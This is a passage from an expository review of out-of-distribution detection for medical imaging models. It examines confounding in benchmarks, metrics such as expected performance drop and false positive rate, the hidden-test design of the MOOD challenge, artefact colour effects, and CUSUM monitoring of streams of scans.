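When a histogram does this well, a perfect score on the same test is weak evidence that a deep detector recognises anatomy or disease. Vasiliuk and colleagues chose glioblastoma scans of the same MRI type and from the same scanner model as the training scans, yet the histogram separated every one from the training data. A brain tumour changes only part of the scan, so a difference in how the two hospitals acquired or processed their images is a likely explanation. The healthy brains differ even more, because they were imaged on scanners from other makers and without a contrast agent. In both cases, the patients' condition is confounded with the source of the scans,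 and Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such hidden differences.

Entropy, dropout and the ensemble, which all rely on deep networks, missed at least 80% of the OOD MRI scans on average, although the histogram result shows that the raw intensities contained enough information to flag most of them. This fits OpenMIBOOD's finding that a change of scanner is easier to detect from a network's early layers than from its last layer.

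One way to reduce the confounding is to take both groups from the same hospital. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) recommend withholding a disease from training, or using patients whom the study's entry criteria excluded. They demonstrated this on intensive-care records rather than images. In one test, they trained detectors on data from patients' last day before discharge and tested them on ventilated patients, excluding any feature that directly recorded ventilation. Their normalizing flow also flagged COVID-19 patients from the same unit with an AUROC above 90%. However, a separate project had collected the COVID-19 records, so the two groups could still differ in ways unrelated to the disease, even within one hospital.

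### Telling retinal photographs from everything else

Simple features may be enough for some clinical filters. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), researchers at the company VUNO built a filter that accepts only colour photographs of the retina. They compared a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet with an ensemble of decision trees that used 39 hand-made features. The most influential features measured whether the picture was round, whether its corners were dark and how smooth its texture was.

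Both filters reached an AUROC of 100% on internal and external images. At the lowest resolution, the trees classified 99.9% of the external images correctly and the ResNet 99.7%. Accuracy overstates how well both filters work, because 14,637 of the 15,234 external images were not retinal photographs, and a filter that rejected every image would have classified 96% of them correctly.

The test is also easier than ordinary OOD detection because both filters were trained on labelled examples of the images they had to reject, including brain scans and X-rays. The skin photographs and one of the endoscopy collections are listed both as training data and as supposedly unseen external data. The result therefore supports using simple features to exclude known kinds of wrong image, but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

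The trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 183 for the ResNet. Without the time spent loading the image and the model, the trees took 16 milliseconds and the ResNet 10, so a hospital that kept the model in memory would gain little or no speed from the trees.

### Correct answers that count as failures

The healthy brains in Vasiliuk and colleagues' test raise another problem. A network that segments schwannomas should mark nothing on them, and it usually did. A scan with no schwannoma scores 100% overlap if the network marks nothing and 0% otherwise, so an average overlap of 85% means the network was right on about 85% of these scans. Entropy also "missed" 85% of them. For glioblastoma, both figures are 86%.

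This is probably because Vasiliuk and colleagues gave a scan the lowest possible entropy score whenever the network marked nothing. The detector therefore accepted the scans that the network had handled correctly, and the benchmark counted each acceptance as an error. Entropy would have worked well for a hospital that only wanted to catch wrong segmentations, despite its very low AUROC of 14% on glioblastoma.

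In a companion paper, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, proposed a measure that takes this into account, the expected performance drop:

EPD = average over OOD scans of (S₀ − S(x)) · a(x)

S₀ is the average segmentation score on ordinary scans, S(x) is the score on scan x, and a(x) is 1 if the detector accepts the scan and 0 if it rejects it. The threshold is again set to accept 95% of ordinary scans. Suppose S₀ is 0.9 and three OOD scans score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Without a detector, the EPD is (0 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.4. If a detector rejects only the last scan, the EPD falls to (0 + 0.4 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.13. Accepting the first scan doesn't raise the EPD, because its score equals S₀.

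On CT, the average EPD was 0.38 without a detector and 0.15 to 0.16 with MOOD-1, SVD or the histogram. On MRI, it was only 0.05 without a detector, so there was little harm to prevent. Entropy had the worst average AUROC but the best EPD on MRI, −0.01, which means that the OOD scans it accepted scored slightly better than ordinary ones.

Researchers can also use EPD to compare detection with making the network more robust. When Vasiliuk and colleagues trained the nodule network with added noise, flips and missing slices, it produced fewer false nodules on OOD scans without a detector than with any of the detectors they tried. But EPD doesn't penalize a detector for rejecting a scan that the network would have handled about as well as an ordinary one, so a hospital would have to count the staff time spent on such scans separately.

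### Which error the 31% measures

Vasiliuk and colleagues describe a mean false positive rate of 31% as "an unacceptably high number of false positives". This sounds as if the detector flagged 31% of normal scans while catching 95% of OOD ones. If so, in a set of 10,000 scans with 1% OOD, it would catch 95 of the 100 OOD scans and flag 3,069 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 95 of its 3,164 alarms, or 3%, would be correct.

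The 31% figure is the share of OOD scans the detector misses, not the share of normal scans it flags. Vasiliuk and colleagues treat ID scans as the positive group, and their companion paper defines the rate as the percentage of abnormal scans misclassified at a threshold that keeps 95% of ID scans. At that threshold, the detector also flags 5% of normal scans. Out of the same 10,000 scans, it correctly flags 69 OOD scans and wrongly flags 495 normal ones, so about 12% of the flagged scans are OOD.

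On the correct reading, hospital staff check fewer than 6% of all scans, but 31 unsuitable scans go undetected. They would have to check almost a third of all scans if the first reading were right.

An average over many shifts can also hide that a detector is useless on one of them. If all the OOD scans came from the new CT scanners, SVD would catch 11 of the 100 and still raise 495 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

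### Hidden anomalies in the MOOD challenge

The organisers of the MOOD challenge try to prevent researchers from tuning detectors to the test. The first edition, described in *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022), provided 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans without apparent anomalies for training. The test scans came from the same two sources, and most of the abnormal ones were normal scans that the organisers had altered, so a detector couldn't succeed only by recognising that a scan came from another hospital.

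The alterations included artificial tumours, heavy blurring, missing slices and a picture of a gorilla inserted into a scan. The gorilla is a reference to an experiment in which many radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to notice a gorilla. The test of whole scans also included a few natural anomalies.

The organisers hide the test in several ways:

- Teams submit their program in a sealed software container, and the organisers run it. The teams never receive the test scans.
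- After a submission, a team sees its results only on four simple "toy" scans per dataset. Three contain a sphere of uniform brightness and one is normal.
- The organisers don't publish the exact anomalies or the proportion of abnormal scans.
- They crop, resample and shift the intensity of all the scans in undisclosed ways, which makes it harder to match them with public copies.

According to *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024*, the design document for a later edition, teams could make three submissions per task but test on the toy scans as often as they liked. They could not use outside training data, which ruled out starting from ImageNet weights.

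The MOOD challenge hides its anomalies, so teams have to invent their own. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) describes a validation set of artificial anomalies, some with smoothed edges. The smoothed ones were meant to show whether a detector had learned only to find the sharp outline of a pasted patch.

Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2023) entered a two-stage detector, described in *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The first stage, designed for the public toy spheres, compares the new scan's histogram with the average training histogram and looks for a spike more than four standard deviations above it. A sphere of uniform brightness produces such a spike because it puts thousands of voxels into one bin. If there is no spike, the second stage flags areas that a diffusion model reconstructs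 badly.

This is a narrower use of the histogram than in Vasiliuk and colleagues' baseline, which compares the whole distribution and can flag a change of scanner. Huijben and colleagues' spike finder can only detect objects of uniform brightness. On their own validation scans, the diffusion stage easily detected blur and uneven brightness but had trouble with stretched anatomy, swapped patches and black slices. The histogram stage couldn't detect the black slices because it ignores voxels with zero intensity to avoid flagging the background.

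An early version of Vasiliuk and colleagues' baseline came second in MOOD 2022, so simple intensity features can do well even when the anomalies are hidden. However, the organisers wrote in *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* that current performance was "not medically relevant".

### Shifts defined by CT settings

*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids mixing hospitals by splitting one collection of head and neck cancer scans by their recorded CT settings. The network predicts how long patients will survive or remain free of cancer. For one split, scans with 2 mm slices are ID and those with 2.5 mm slices are OOD. The other splits use pixel spacing, exposure time and X-ray tube current. Each test has 100 ID and 100 OOD scans.

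Zhao and colleagues scored the predictions with the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the network ranks in the right order of risk. It fell on the OOD scans in all 16 combinations of setting and outcome, by 0.1 to 30 points. The largest drops are uncertain because some outcomes were rare. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had cancer return in nearby lymph nodes, so a test set of 100 has about six such cases. The patients scanned with different settings may also have differed in other ways.

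Standard detectors performed near or below chance here. Averaged over the four settings, the energy score had an AUROC between 41% and 45%, depending on the outcome, and the maximum softmax probability had one between 50% and 55%. Zhao and colleagues explain that the network's logits describe when an event is likely to happen, so a large logit doesn't mean that the network is confident in a class.

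They proposed a score based on the hazard h(t), the predicted chance of an event in a time interval for a patient who has reached that interval without one:

HazardDev(x) = Σₜ [h(t) − h̄(t)]

Here h̄ is the average for the training patients. This score reached average AUROCs of 56% to 59%. Since h̄ is the same for everyone, the score ranks patients by their total predicted hazard. It could therefore flag an ordinary scan as OOD because the patient has an unusually aggressive cancer, and it would never flag a scan because the predicted hazard is unusually low.

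The AUROC was also a poor guide to harm. For cancer returning in the lymph nodes, the change in slice thickness lowered the C-index by 16 points, but HazardDev detected it with an AUROC of only 52%. The change in pixel spacing lowered the C-index by less than 3 points and was easier to detect, with an AUROC of 61%. Across all 16 combinations, the rank correlation between harm and HazardDev's AUROC was 0.05. The test sets are small, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 4 points, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

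Zhao and colleagues also resampled the scans to a common resolution, which probably removed some of the differences in pixel spacing and slice thickness. A hospital wouldn't need an image-based detector for these shifts, because it could check the settings recorded in the scan file before running the network.

### Artefacts that resemble the lesion

File headers don't record artefacts such as ink on a patient's skin. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, researchers at Oxford tested whether an artefact's appearance affects detection. They trained networks from random weights to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using images without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors, with 3,795 settings in all, on images with ink or charts of different colours. The study used seven benchmarks in total, some with X-rays or images of industrial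 products.

Most detectors flagged red ink more reliably than black ink, even though red looks more like the lesions in the training data, which should make it harder to flag. For nearest neighbours, the AUROC was 85.7% on red ink and 70.1% on ink of other colours. For the Mahalanobis distance, it was 77.0% and 63.6%. Across the ink and chart tests, AUROC was on average 7.1 points lower for colours dissimilar to the lesions with feature-based detectors, and 1.5 points lower with confidence-based ones.

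The missed ink was not harmless. Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9.

Red ink might be easier to detect for some other reason, such as where doctors put it. The researchers therefore recoloured the charts digitally without changing their shape or texture. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%. Giving charts of other colours the average colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. The direction of both changes supports their explanation, but the effect is much smaller than for ink.

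The chest X-ray experiment is stronger evidence, because it changed the training images instead of the artefact. The researchers trained one set of networks to recognise an enlarged heart on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, and another set on X-rays in which they had darkened the heart. They then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. Networks trained on bright hearts were 6.3% better at detecting bright squares, and networks trained on dark hearts were 4.3% better at detecting dark ones.

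A possible cause is that the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. The researchers found that differences in artefact colour tended to lie in those directions, so even a large colour difference added little to the score. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar ink. Varying the colours of the training images worked less reliably.

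The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* gives two reasons for caution. First, only 22 images had red ink alone. Second, the significance test compared red with green ink over 25 retrained networks, so it shows that the effect recurs when the network is retrained, but not that it would recur with other photographs.

The second is tuning on OOD data. For each type of artefact, the researchers report the setting that detected it best, which for the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-18 means the best of 66 layers. A hospital without examples of the artefact would probably get worse results. The choice of layer can also hide the effect, since red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple at some layers.

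### Monitoring a stream of scans

A detector that raises too many false alarms on single images may still reveal that something has changed at a hospital. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, with methods factories use to monitor production. Most of the team work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

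For chest X-rays, they trained a network to tell healthy from abnormal images and measured how similar each new image's features were to the average training features. A control chart then flagged any image whose similarity was more than three standard deviations from the training mean. They used the network's features because simple brightness and texture statistics, which were enough in the retinal study, had not been enough to separate chest X-rays from other medical images.

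This rule caught 98.4% of images that weren't chest X-rays and flagged 0.9% of those that were. If 1% of images were OOD, about half of the flagged images would be OOD. When children's chest X-rays were the OOD images, the rule caught 85.4% of them but also flagged 14.9% of adult ones, so at the same 1% rate only about 5% of the flagged images would be children's. If the similarities followed a normal distribution that stayed the same after training, the three-sigma rule would flag only about 0.3% of ordinary images.

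The detector may have flagged the children's images for reasons other than age. It also flagged 85.2% of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, almost the same share as for children. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that the hospital or the imaging technique could explain the change they detected.

To monitor a stream, they averaged the similarities of each day's images and tracked the averages with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For a daily value xᵢ that might drift upwards from its normal mean μ₀,

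Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with the signs reversed, tracks downward drifts, such as a fall in similarity. Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 4, both in standard deviations of the daily value, and a new machine raises that value by 1.5 every day. No single day crosses a three-sigma limit, but the sum grows by 1 a day and passes 4 on the fifth day.

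In the chest X-ray simulation, a hospital received 100 images a day. During the first month, up to 1% of them were not chest X-rays, and from day 31 the share rose to between 2% and 4%. CUSUM raised an alarm on day 31. The three-sigma chart of daily averages was much less effective. In a similar test with CT slices taken from the wrong direction, CUSUM reacted two days after the change, and the three-sigma chart reacted on day 34.

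CUSUM suits mixed batches, unlike the batch test that Kirichenko and colleagues criticised, because it tests for a lasting change in the daily average. A steady rate of false alarms is part of the normal mean, so it doesn't accumulate.

The simulations were simpler than conditions in a working hospital. The changes were sudden, and the researchers assembled the daily batches from public datasets rather than a clinic's dated scans. For the CT test, they had also trained the feature extractor on labelled examples of the wrong views. When they simulated the arrival of children's X-rays, the chart raised some alarms before the change happened. The chart also doesn't show what caused an alarm, so staff would still have to inspect the recent images to find out.
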